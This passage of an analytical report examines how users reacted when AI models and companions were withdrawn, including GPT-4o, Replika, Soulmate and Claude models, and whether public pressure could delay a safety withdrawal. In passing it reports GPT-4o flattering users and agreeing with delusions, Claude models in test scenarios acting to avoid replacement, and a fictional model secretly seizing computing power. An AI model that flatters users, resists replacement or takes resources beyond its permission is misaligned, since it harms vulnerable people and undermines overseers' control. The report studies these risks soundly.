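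Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the families suing OpenAI, and other plaintiffs' lawyers believe that their lawsuits pushed the company to act. They have an interest in saying so, but they may be right. Restoring GPT-4o a second time, after Altman had publicly said that it was harming some users, would have been awkward to defend in court. The timing supports their argument less well, since OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT for more than five months after the first of these suits was filed, and Altman promised two months after the filing to keep it available for the time being. Legal risk may have made OpenAI less willing to reverse the retirement, but it did not force a quick removal.

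The most direct explanation is that OpenAI had made a firmer decision. Its executives had learned from the August protest how attached some subscribers were to one model. By February they had prepared for the reaction, so the same complaints gave them little reason to reconsider. But this explanation depends on the others, since executives may have been firm because they knew that few people used the model, feared more lawsuits, or thought GPT-5.2 was good enough.

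With only two removals to compare, and so many differences between them, each explanation fits the outcome about equally well. The other models that OpenAI retired on 13 February don't help much, because none of them had a comparable campaign behind it. OpenAI could have separated some of the effects on users by retiring GPT-4o more gradually, for example by giving randomly chosen subscribers 15 or 90 days' notice and comparing how many in each group cancelled. To learn what would have made OpenAI change its mind, we would still need to know whether its executives ever considered restoring GPT-4o in February, and how many cancellations they were prepared to accept.

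## How have users reacted when other AI models and companions were withdrawn?

People were grieving for other AI companions well before OpenAI removed GPT-4o, but companies less often restore what they have removed. Among the best-documented cases, the only company besides OpenAI to do so was the maker of the companion app Replika, and only for some users. Other companies went ahead with their withdrawals, although their users sounded just as upset.

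### Replika's sudden change

Replika lets people design an AI companion and talk to it, and roughly half of its users treat theirs as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened the app's age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere.

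Luka gave users no warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject." Some users wrote that they were in crisis, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) measured the reaction on Reddit. They used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika communities in January and February 2023.

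| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

After the removal, the share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, so the removal is the likely cause. Even some of the posts counted as positive were jokes about the companions' odd behaviour or fond memories of how they used to be.

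The evidence of harm to mental health is weaker. The 63 posts, well under 1% of the total, came from a search for phrases such as "I feel alone". When the researchers read 100 posts on serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly described a struggle, though 32 of those 34 blamed the changes to Replika.

Replika users mentioned refunds about five times as often as mental health problems. Replika sold yearly subscriptions and a $299.99 lifetime subscription, so some people had paid far in advance for a companion that had just changed. ChatGPT Plus subscribers paid by the month, which may be one reason so few #keep4o posts asked for compensation.

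De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. The users rated how much they would mourn each loss on a scale of 0 to 100, giving Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as Replika, but to mourn Replika more. Replika's chief executive helped recruit the participants through the company's own communities, so they were probably more devoted than the average user.

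### Does it help to offer the old version back?

In an online experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, while others read that nothing had changed. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the original. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, again out of 100.

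| | No way back | Option to return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

The option to return reduced mourning by about a quarter, but left it far higher than among people whose companion had not changed. It also made people slightly more upset when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. These results suggest that restoring a model repairs only part of the damage, although participants were reacting to a short imaginary scenario, and most thought of their companion as a friend and paid nothing for it.

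Another experiment, with 302 users, is more relevant to GPT-5 because it tested reactions to improvements. Some participants read that their companion now understood context better and kept to the subject. They expected to mourn a little more than people whose companion stayed the same (21 versus 14), and were much more likely to feel that the original was gone (46 versus 18). Expected mourning rose to 40 among people who read that the improved companion was also talking to 8,000 other users and was in love with 600 of them.

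This study appeared eight months before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. When the company assumed that nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade, there was already some evidence that people can mourn a companion after one.

### Soulmate closes for good

Soulmate, a smaller companion app, shut down completely in September 2023. Its users had about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*.

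Jaime Banks, who studies how people relate to machines, saw users discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered her open-ended questions about the loss and how they were coping. Most described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. One man, who had lost a companion called Anne, told Banks, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life."

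Banks's participants knew they had been talking to software. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that they considered their feelings real even if the companion was not. Their reactions varied, and a few were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks worked.

Many users prepared for the end together with their companions. Most coped by saving the companion's personality so that they could recreate it on another service. According to Lai's summary of the study, users who thought their companion could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it, while those who thought it existed only inside Soulmate mourned a permanent death.

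Soulmate's users had less leverage than GPT-4o's because they could not threaten to cancel subscriptions to a service that was closing entirely. Banks asked about loss and coping, so the study can't show how many users tried to stop the closure, but it describes people saying goodbye and making copies more than campaigning.

### Hope can prolong the loss

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people on Reddit make sense of such endings. They collected posts from five communities: one for Character.AI, one for Replika, one for chatbots in general and two for people in relationships with AI. From 307,717 readable posts, they used an AI model to pick out 86,551 that seemed to be about losing or leaving a companion. They read about 800 posts closely, stopping when new ones no longer added to their categories.

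The paper's introduction probably overcounts when it refers to more than 80,000 posts about endings. In a test on 500 posts, the researchers found 50 about an ending. The model picked out 68, but 27 of those were not about endings. If the same error rates hold for the whole collection, the true number would be about 30,000 to 50,000. About 84% of the selected posts also came from the Character.AI community, so the collection is weaker evidence about ChatGPT than its size suggests.

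In the close reading, many users distinguished their companion from the company's technology and saw an update as something the company had done to the companion. One wrote that a Claude upgrade had "possessed" her AI soulmate. These users often believed that the real companion was still there and could be rescued, so they reloaded old chats, looked for ways around the restrictions and tried again when the result disappointed them. One user described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain".

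People who thought the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find the most closure, even when it hurt. A few users saw the companion and the model as the same thing. One had "an entire AI family" in GPT-4o and concluded that GPT-5 could inherit the family's memories but would not be the same beings.

This does not prove that hope keeps people from accepting the loss. People who believe a companion can be recovered have a reason to post a request for help, while those who have accepted the loss are more likely to write a reflection or nothing at all. People who choose to leave may also have been more ready to do so. The study used single posts and did not follow anyone over time.

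If they are right, though, a half-finished withdrawal may be especially hard on attached users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages, and each stage gave people some reason to think they could still get it back.

This seems to conflict with the finding that an option to return reduces mourning, but people in that experiment could actually return to the original, whereas many of the Reddit users could only hope to. A company could reasonably restore a model or say clearly that it is gone. Vague statements such as "no plans to sunset 4o" may be worse for attached users than either option.

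### Designing an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companies plan for endings from the start. They want users to be able to choose a clear ending, and to get help moving on so that they don't keep trying to repair the loss. They also want apps to treat role-play as practice for dealing with people and to steer users towards friends and family.

Their mock-up companion is a cloud, which people already expect to disappear. When a user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests it may be time to finish. It then reviews what the user has learned, holds a shared farewell and offers to help write a message to a real person.

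This would suit a coaching app better than ChatGPT, where the same model may be someone's friend, editor and programming tool. It also assumes that users have people to turn to, which the researchers admit is not always true. They have not tested any of the designs.

Their advice on running a service is easier to apply to a general-purpose model:

- Assess how users are likely to understand a change before making it, with the help of experts in grief.
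- Run the old and new models side by side for a while.
- Let users export their conversations in a format that other programs can read.
- Add a "sunset mode", in which the companion itself can talk about the coming change.

OpenAI did some of this in February 2026, when it gave 15 days' notice and consulted well-being experts. But a sunset mode could easily backfire, because users who already distrust a company may see any such message as manipulation. #keep4o campaigners, for example, suspected OpenAI of scripting what GPT-4o said about its replacement.

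### China bans companions that encourage dependence

In the largest recent case, the chatbots Doubao and Qwen both removed their companion features when new Chinese regulations took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. Five government departments had issued the regulations that April to protect users from AI services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships".

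Alibaba shut down Qwen's companions at once. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their companions to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them permanently on 15 October. Users had created more than 8 million Doubao characters by May 2024, when the app had 26 million monthly users. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, although most may never have made a character.

A postgraduate student named Li had talked to her companion, based on a video game character, for more than five hours a day. She said that it had pulled her out of self-doubt and that no companion she built elsewhere felt the same. Another user had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a companion modelled on her ex-boyfriend. She admitted that it had become an addiction and kept her from moving on, but she joined a group defending users' rights and said she would gladly pay to get it back.

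Tang, who used her characters to develop stories, tried the sister app, Maoxiang, but gave up on it because of its advertisements and because the AI kept falling out of character. On 1 August she joined other users protesting on the social media app Xiaohongshu. Sixth Tone did not report that the withdrawal was reversed.

These protesters faced a harder task than Replika's users. Italy's regulator had objected to children seeing sexual content, so Luka could check ages and restore the feature for existing customers. The Chinese rules targeted emotional dependence, and it may be hard to tell a companion that users love from one that makes them dependent.

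It is also hard to judge such a rule by how users react to it. The woman with the copy of her ex-boyfriend said the companion was bad for her, but losing it still made her miserable. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article on mental health apps, warns that sudden withdrawal may be most dangerous in rare cases such as delusional attachment. A withdrawal could therefore hurt some of the people it is meant to protect.

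### GPT-5.1, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet

Protests have been much smaller when general-purpose models other than GPT-4o were withdrawn. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. When it launched GPT-5.2 in December, it had said that paying users would keep GPT-5.1 for three months, but some seem to have learned of this only from a message in the app shortly before the model was removed.

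In an OpenAI forum thread titled *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, users complained that GPT-5.2 was condescending, lost track of conversations and made fictional characters lifeless. One user had made GPT-5.1 the co-author of an artistic project and asked how anyone could work on something long-term when versions disappeared every few months. Another poster, who seemed to speak for OpenAI, asked for examples but warned that "model retirement decisions can't be reversed from a forum thread."

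A similar plea, *The New Models Feel Corporate*, received 31 likes on a forum. The petition to keep GPT-4o had almost 21,000 signatures around the time of the model's final removal, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*. Likes and signatures are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

GPT-5.1 had been available for only four months, so people had less time to grow attached to it. Some may also have decided that protest was pointless. One person in the thread told OpenAI to stop pretending to listen, since it had retired GPT-4o despite all the feedback.

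The thread also contains some evidence that people can move on when they have time. One user kept using GPT-4o until GPT-5.1 had improved enough, then switched and never regretted it. The user wanted OpenAI to allow the same overlap again.

OpenAI also retired GPT-4.5 in 2026, but there was no protest on the scale of #keep4o. Most subscribers had already permanently lost access to that model in August 2025, so its retirement affected few people.

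Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025 after six months' notice. In early August, about 200 people held a mock funeral for it in a San Francisco warehouse, where they gave eulogies and staged a ritual to resurrect the model. Some of the affection was sincere, but the event was more a farewell than a campaign to restore the model, and Anthropic did not bring it back.

### Anthropic's alternative

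In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models and to interview each model before retiring it. Staff ask the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models, though Anthropic does not promise to act on them.

Anthropic first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who valued particular models. The company then published a guide to help people switch.

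Anthropic had several reasons for the policy besides users' feelings. It is unsure whether its models have interests that matter morally, and researchers may want to study old models. It was also worried about safety, because some Claude models in fictional test scenarios had behaved badly to avoid being replaced when they had no acceptable way to object. The company hoped that retiring models more gently would give future models less reason to do so.

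Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a model with devoted admirers, on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to paying users of the Claude app and to developers who asked for access. The company did not promise to do the same for other models.

Keeping a model available is expensive because it occupies costly chips even when few people use it, though storing its weights is cheap. Suppose one copy of an old model needs eight chips at $2 an hour each. Running it all year would cost about $140,000, excluding engineers' pay. A large company could easily afford that for one model with a small following. But Anthropic says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and a popular model would need many copies.

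Preserving the weights would make it somewhat easier to withdraw a model for safety reasons, because the company could act on early evidence and restore the model if the danger turned out to be smaller than it feared. The company could also let approved researchers study the problem. But it would have to protect the stored weights from theft, especially if the model could help someone build a weapon.

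Users would probably get less comfort from this. A person who misses a nightly conversation can't talk to a model in storage, and knowing that it still exists might keep them hoping for its return. Continued access, which Anthropic provided for Opus 3, would help them much more, but a company could hardly offer it for a model withdrawn for harming its users.

The interviews would help little in an emergency. They could even make a withdrawal harder to defend if the company published an answer in favor of keeping the model available.

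### What the cases have in common

The kind of attachment users had is the hardest thing to compare across these withdrawals. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) argues that researchers often claim attachment without testing for it. In developmental psychology, attachment requires that someone miss a particular partner, turn to that partner for safety when distressed, and draw on the security the partner provides to explore the world. Some users describe their companions in this way, but the studies of these withdrawals did not test whether they met these criteria. The table therefore uses "attachment" in the everyday sense.

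| Case | Notice | Substitute | Attachment that users described | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika's erotic role-play, 2023 | None | Same companion without the feature | Often romantic | Restored after seven weeks for existing users |
| Soulmate, 2023 | About a week | None; many users made copies elsewhere | Friendship and romance | Closed for good |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2025 | Six months | Newer Claude models | Affection, partly playful | Not restored |
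| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Companionship and work | Promised back to paying users in about a day |
| GPT-4.5 in the Plus plan, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Little documented | Not restored |
| Claude Opus 3, January 2026 | Six months | Newer Claude models | Affection for its character | Kept for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | GPT-5.2 | Mainly companionship | Not restored |
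| GPT-5.1, March 2026 | Three months | GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | Creative work and conversation | Not restored |
| Qwen companions, July 2026 | Little or none | None | Little documented | No reversal reported |
| Doubao companions, July 2026 | About two weeks, then three months to move | Sister app | Romance, support and storytelling | No reversal reported |

Users grieved in most of these cases, whatever the company did. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that users often reacted to updates, filters and shutdowns much as they would to a breakup. But the review included only studies of dependence or grief, so it can't show how common such reactions are. GPT-4o was more unusual because people mourned one model inside a general-purpose product that was still running.

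Both companies that reversed a removal had given no notice. OpenAI also gave no notice when it took GPT-4.5 from Plus subscribers, but it did not return the model. Shock may make a protest more effective, or companies may give more notice when they have thought a decision through and are less likely to change it.

How easily a company could reverse its decision seems to matter more. Luka and OpenAI still had the old version, could afford to run it, and had paying customers asking for it. Soulmate was closing, GPT-4.5 was too expensive, and the Chinese companies had to obey new rules. But this explanation was formed after the outcomes were known, and the table covers only a few cases that attracted attention. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o to the app in February 2026, when it was still running versions of the model for developers.

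## Could public resistance stop a withdrawal made for safety?

Public resistance is unlikely to stop a developer from withdrawing a model in an obvious emergency. It is much more likely to delay a withdrawal when the harm builds up slowly or people disagree about how serious it is. GPT-4o was a case of that kind, and OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for more than three months after Altman publicly said it was harming some users. Published safety plans deal mostly with sudden catastrophes, so a developer facing a slower harm has few rules to cite when users object.

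### What developers have planned

One argument for offering a powerful model only through an app or API is that the developer can withdraw it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about OpenAI's main safety policy, describes the misuse of such models as relatively low-stakes, partly because they "can be undeployed if clearly misused". This reasoning depends heavily on the misuse being clear.

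*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for withdrawing models. The plan covers only models whose developer still controls access, since nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. The paper describes five kinds of correction, and OpenAI used something like three of them on GPT-4o, though not always for safety reasons.

| Kind of correction | Example | Closest step with GPT-4o |
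| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on who can use the model | Admit only an approved list of users | Paying users only, from August 2025 |
| Limits on how often | Cap the number of prompts per hour | None documented |
| Limits on abilities or features | Filter out dangerous answers | Routing of sensitive conversations, from September 2025 |
| Limits on purposes | Ban high-stakes uses | None documented |
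| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market | Retirement from ChatGPT, February 2026 |

O'Brien and colleagues prefer narrow corrections where these are enough, because users depend on a model more the longer they have it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which lasted five days, fits the same pattern. O'Brien and colleagues focus mainly on businesses whose software would break, and they leave for later research which users a withdrawal would hurt most.

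OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company's leaders withdraw a model after release, but it contains no explicit rule for when they must. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the framework in September 2026, when it gave a model the highest danger rating, Critical, for the first time. Most of the framework's requirements apply before release. After release, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working, and an internal Safety Advisory Group can fast-track its review of an urgent risk. The group aims to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the danger. OpenAI's leaders then decide what to do, and the board can overrule them.

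On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It refers to an incident response plan, under which teams investigate and contain safety problems in released models, but its section on incidents does not mention withdrawal. OpenAI does promise to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. This record could serve as a list of triggers for withdrawal, but it could settle arguments only if users had seen it before the model was withdrawn.

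Other developers' policies have a similar emphasis. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing after deployment and conditions for halting development as usual features. Testing a released model is useful only if the developer knows how to respond to a bad result.

### Lost revenue

The protests over GPT-4o probably cost OpenAI little. Withdrawing a company's main model in an emergency could cost far more, especially without a substitute. OpenAI expected its annual revenue rate to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, which is about $55 million a day from all its products. That is more than the $48 million a year it would have lost if 1% of its subscribers had cancelled in August. Subscribers pay in advance, so the revenue would not stop at once, but many would want refunds.

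A loss of that size is small beside a real catastrophe, but the developer would not pay for the whole catastrophe. Suppose that a dangerous model might cause $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear a tenth through lawsuits and lost business. Shutting the model down for a week costs the developer $385 million. On money alone, it should act if the chance of disaster is above about 4%:

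- developer: $385 million ÷ $10 billion ≈ 3.9%
- everyone together: $385 million ÷ $100 billion ≈ 0.4%

The second figure leaves out the harm the shutdown would do to users, so the true threshold for society is somewhat higher. Across a wide range of probabilities, the public would still want the model withdrawn, but the developer would lose money by withdrawing it. Financial pressure therefore matters most when the danger is uncertain, as it usually is at first.

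OpenAI has accepted large costs for safety, at least before release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It did so after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be dangerous. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research. But no customer lost a product they were using, so the episode doesn't show whether OpenAI would be willing to anger the public for safety.

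Competition makes the problem worse, because customers of a cautious company can move to a less cautious one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could insure each other, as shipowners do through mutual clubs, so that a company forced to withdraw a model would recover part of its loss.

### Harm from sudden loss

Many GPT-4o users described grief, and some said the model had kept them alive. Nobody has measured how often its removal led to a serious crisis. At an invented rate of one in 10,000, it would have done so for 80 of the roughly 800,000 people who chose the model each day.

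If a model threatened thousands of lives, the prospect of 80 crises would be a reason to have help ready, but not to leave the model running. If the danger were like the harms that families blame on GPT-4o, a sudden removal might hurt about as many people as it protected, and some people would be in both groups. A developer that delayed the removal for this reason might be making the right decision, but a delay to protect revenue would be hard to defend.

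O'Brien and colleagues propose telling customers about a withdrawal in order of urgency. Safety-critical customers, such as companies that make mental health apps, would be told first and get help switching to another system. For individual subscribers, a public announcement, an email and updates on a website might be enough. But many people used GPT-4o through an ordinary ChatGPT subscription for the same purpose as a mental health app, with no company in between to look after them. Some individual subscribers therefore need the early notice and help that the plan reserves for businesses.

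### No equivalent replacement

Campaigners often argued that nothing could replace GPT-4o. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in April 2025, when it went back to a version called GG rather than an older one that was worse at coding.

In an emergency, a developer can replace a withdrawn model with a worse one. People who use a chatbot for emails or homework could manage with last year's model for a few weeks, and those who miss a companion would be unhappy but would still have a working service. The lack of an equally good replacement would therefore rarely stop a withdrawal if only one version of a model were faulty.

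The problem is much more serious if the danger comes from what the model can do. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Any equally capable replacement would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands. But security teams want the same ability so they can repair flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". Withdrawing such a model could weaken defences when people most needed them.

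Returning to an older model may not be safe either. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional scenarios, a model secretly hacks into other users' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

Of the five practical limits, the lack of a safe substitute is the most likely to matter in a real emergency. A company can choose to accept lost revenue or angry customers, but it can't move users to a substitute it hasn't built.

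### Less supervised routes

After GPT-4o left ChatGPT, some users rebuilt their companions through the API, where the app's protections did not apply. Others could turn to models whose weights were already public.

A withdrawal can still reduce harm overall when some users do this. Suppose that 90% of users accept a replacement that is half as risky, while 10% move to an unsupervised version with *k* times the original risk. The total risk, compared with leaving everything as it was, is:

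0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × *k* = 0.45 + 0.1*k*

The total falls if *k* is below 5.5. The calculation assumes that the people who move are no more vulnerable than the rest, which is doubtful. If the most attached users are also the most at risk, a much smaller increase in danger could cancel the benefit.

OpenAI could have closed the API route by retiring the GPT-4o snapshots at the same time. If a model could help someone make a weapon, its developer would have to do this, because a determined attacker would need only one remaining way to access it. The developer still could not stop that attacker from using another company's model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does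 not meaningfully add to the overall risk. If the same reasoning applied to withdrawals, a company could argue that removing its model was pointless once a rival offered something similar, and users who wanted the model back would have good reason to repeat that argument.

### Targets that reward use

OpenAI released the sycophantic HH version of GPT-4o after tests in which users liked it and came back more often. Six months later, during its "Code Orange", the company set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

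Such a goal does its damage early, when staff are deciding whether they have a problem, since nobody is likely to defend it while a model is helping to cause a disaster. In a usage report, a person who talks to a chatbot for eight hours a day looks like a success. Staff will see that person's conversations differently only if they already suspect harm. In April 2025, the team that suspected a problem was overruled.

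OpenAI's rules leave that risk in place. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and under the framework it cannot "filibuster" a decision by the company's leaders, who are also responsible for growth. O'Brien and colleagues suggest spreading the authority more widely, as Toyota did when it let any production-line worker stop the line. In their scenario of the hacking model, a security team leader shuts the model down at about five in the morning while the chief executive is asleep.

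OpenAI adopted a version of this idea for its internal research in August 2026. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alarm about a training run or test, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A similar rule for ChatGPT would be harder to accept, because a false alarm could interrupt hundreds of millions of people, and after a few false alarms users would distrust a real one.

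### Reasons not to generalise from GPT-4o

OpenAI told users in August 2025 that GPT-5 was better, not that GPT-4o was unsafe, so the protesters never had to weigh their wish to keep the model against a danger to other people. Some of them might have accepted the loss if the company had shown that GPT-4o was helping people make weapons, but nobody has asked them.

OpenAI could also reverse its decision easily, because GPT-4o was still running for other customers. After a safety withdrawal, the company would have to explain why a model it had just called dangerous was now acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues want "an extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

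OpenAI did not reverse its February 2026 retirement of GPT-4o, although posting under #keep4o was at its peak. It also kept routing, which many subscribers hated. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 shows that even a leading company's models can become unavailable for a time, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would have suspended them on its own.

Together, these are good reasons to think protest alone would not keep a model running through an obvious emergency. OpenAI reversed the removal in August, but it had little to lose by giving in.

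### When the harm is slow or disputed

Many dangers are not obvious. A model might make a small share of its users more isolated each month, or help criminals slightly more than its developer had thought. With no obvious moment to act, waiting another week for better evidence would always seem reasonable. Meanwhile, users already know what they would lose if the model were withdrawn.

OpenAI's thresholds do not fit such harms well. The Preparedness Framework defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other things, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but these must come from a single incident. The deaths that families blame on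 GPT-4o happened one at a time over many months. Neither threshold would have required OpenAI to withdraw the model, even if every claim in the lawsuits were true.

OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a tracked danger in April 2025 and chose to handle it through other policies. Its newer framework includes "harmful manipulation", mainly to address influence campaigns, but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. It has good reasons to leave these harms out of a system built for catastrophes, because they are hard to measure and an emergency shutdown is a crude response to them. But executives must then use their own judgement to decide whether to withdraw a model, and public pressure can sway their judgement more easily than it can change a fixed rule.

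OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August even though it had already acknowledged some of the model's failures with vulnerable users. In October, Altman promised to keep it for the time being, despite the harm he described. OpenAI removed it 190 days after the first attempt. Public pressure was probably one reason for the delay, though the company may also have believed that routing sensitive conversations to other models was enough, or wanted a better replacement first. The protest did not stop OpenAI from partly withdrawing the model during those months by restricting its use in sensitive conversations.

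Even an obvious emergency might look doubtful from outside. If a developer discovered that its model gave people a new way to make a pathogen, it could not publish the details, and users would have to take its word. Many #keep4o supporters already believed that OpenAI had misled them about its plans, and they might well have treated a vague announcement about safety as an excuse for saving money. Confirmation from an outside expert or a government agency would help, but a developer has to arrange for it before an emergency happens.

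### Is attachment itself a safety problem?

The OpenAI employee known as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped for its early death, in a post that has since disappeared from X. The remark was unkind to people who loved the model, but there is a serious argument for roon's view. If a model flatters people, some of them will become fond of it and defend it. The behaviour that makes it harmful then also makes it harder to remove, even if the model has no plans or desires. If a developer gives in to protests, flawed models that people love will stay available longer than other flawed models.

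OpenAI defines loss of control partly as the inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its tests measure a model's autonomy and capacity for deception, so they would not detect a model that stayed in service because a million people wanted it to. Still, OpenAI never lost control of GPT-4o in this sense, since it could switch the model off at any time and did so twice in ChatGPT.

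Users' reports are evidence about a model, and a developer has to consider them along with everything else it knows. Treating every defence of a model as a symptom of manipulation is a mistake. A user with a disability who explains why GPT-4o is useful may be right, and if protest counts as proof of manipulation, nothing users say could count in a model's favour.

### What users are owed

Campaigners have the opposite concern, that a company wrongs its users when it removes a model without their agreement. Wu reports that Luo and Chen Ying Claude, in a 2026 preprint, describe discontinuing a model as a form of "dispossession". They argue that existing legal and ethical frameworks do not adequately address the relationships and ways of working that users lose.

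Users have some claim on OpenAI because it encouraged them to build routines around ChatGPT, earned money from those routines, and left users with most of the burden when it removed a model. But a dangerous model might hurt many people who never agreed to its use, so its users can't have a right to keep it running. Similarly, a tenant is entitled to notice before an eviction, but the fire service can clear a burning building at once, and the landlord may still owe the tenants help afterwards. In an emergency, users could lose their claim to notice but keep their claims to an explanation, a refund and their own data.

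Lai argues that when people use a model as a companion, how fairly a company makes a change can matter as much as the technical result. Lai warns about "platform-bound companionship", in which a companion's identity depends so closely on one company's systems that users experience any change as both a bereavement and an injustice. Lai proposes "end-of-life" options, such as archives, continued access to the old model for those who want it, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to another model.

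Only some of these would still be appropriate if a model were withdrawn for safety. An archive of old conversations is nearly always harmless, but continued access to the model would defeat the purpose of withdrawing it. Moving a companion to another model falls somewhere in between, because it eases the loss but also helps users rebuild the companion somewhere with less supervision. If the old companion had spent months agreeing with a user's delusion, the new one might continue to do so.

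It is also uncertain whether fair treatment makes people protest less. OpenAI gave subscribers notice and an explanation in February 2026, but a protest still followed. OpenAI may owe its users a fair process anyway, but it should not count on that process to reduce protest.

### Notice and speed

Long notice gives people time to save their work, try other models and say goodbye, but it also keeps the dangerous model running. The harm from waiting depends on the kind of danger, as two invented examples show. In the first, each day brings a 0.1% chance of a disaster. In the second, the model seriously harms one more person a week than its replacement would. Both examples use notice periods that OpenAI gave for versions of GPT-4o.

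| Notice | Chance of disaster while waiting | Extra people harmed slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0 |
| 15 days | 1.5% | 2 |
| 91 days | 9% | 13 |
| 184 days | 17% | 26 |

If the disaster would kill 5,000 people, 15 days of notice would lead to 75 deaths on average, which no amount of time to say goodbye could justify. In the second case, the same notice would lead to harm for two more people, but a sudden removal could easily harm more than that. Two weeks' notice would therefore be sensible, while six months would be hard to defend.

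When the danger is deliberate misuse, advance notice can also help the people misusing the model. If a developer announces that it will withdraw a model in a month because the model is too good at hacking, criminals learn what it can do and how long they have to use it.

A developer can sometimes avoid choosing between immediate withdrawal and advance notice by blocking the dangerous use at once and giving notice for the rest. If a model can give dangerous answers about viruses, a filter can block those answers immediately while everyone else has a month to move. O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish containing a problem from repairing it. OpenAI attempted this kind of containment by routing sensitive conversations to a different model. The approach works less well if the fault affects everything the model writes, because no filter can remove a tendency to agree with people and leave the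 conversation otherwise unchanged.

### What a developer could prepare

A developer could do much of the work before knowing which model it will have to withdraw, starting with a tested fallback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, depending on the customer. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in about a day in April 2025, so it has the technical ability to switch models quickly. But a fallback has to be free of the same danger, and it should respond well to someone who has just lost a companion. In August 2025, OpenAI moved people to a model that still handled psychosis and mania badly in difficult tests.

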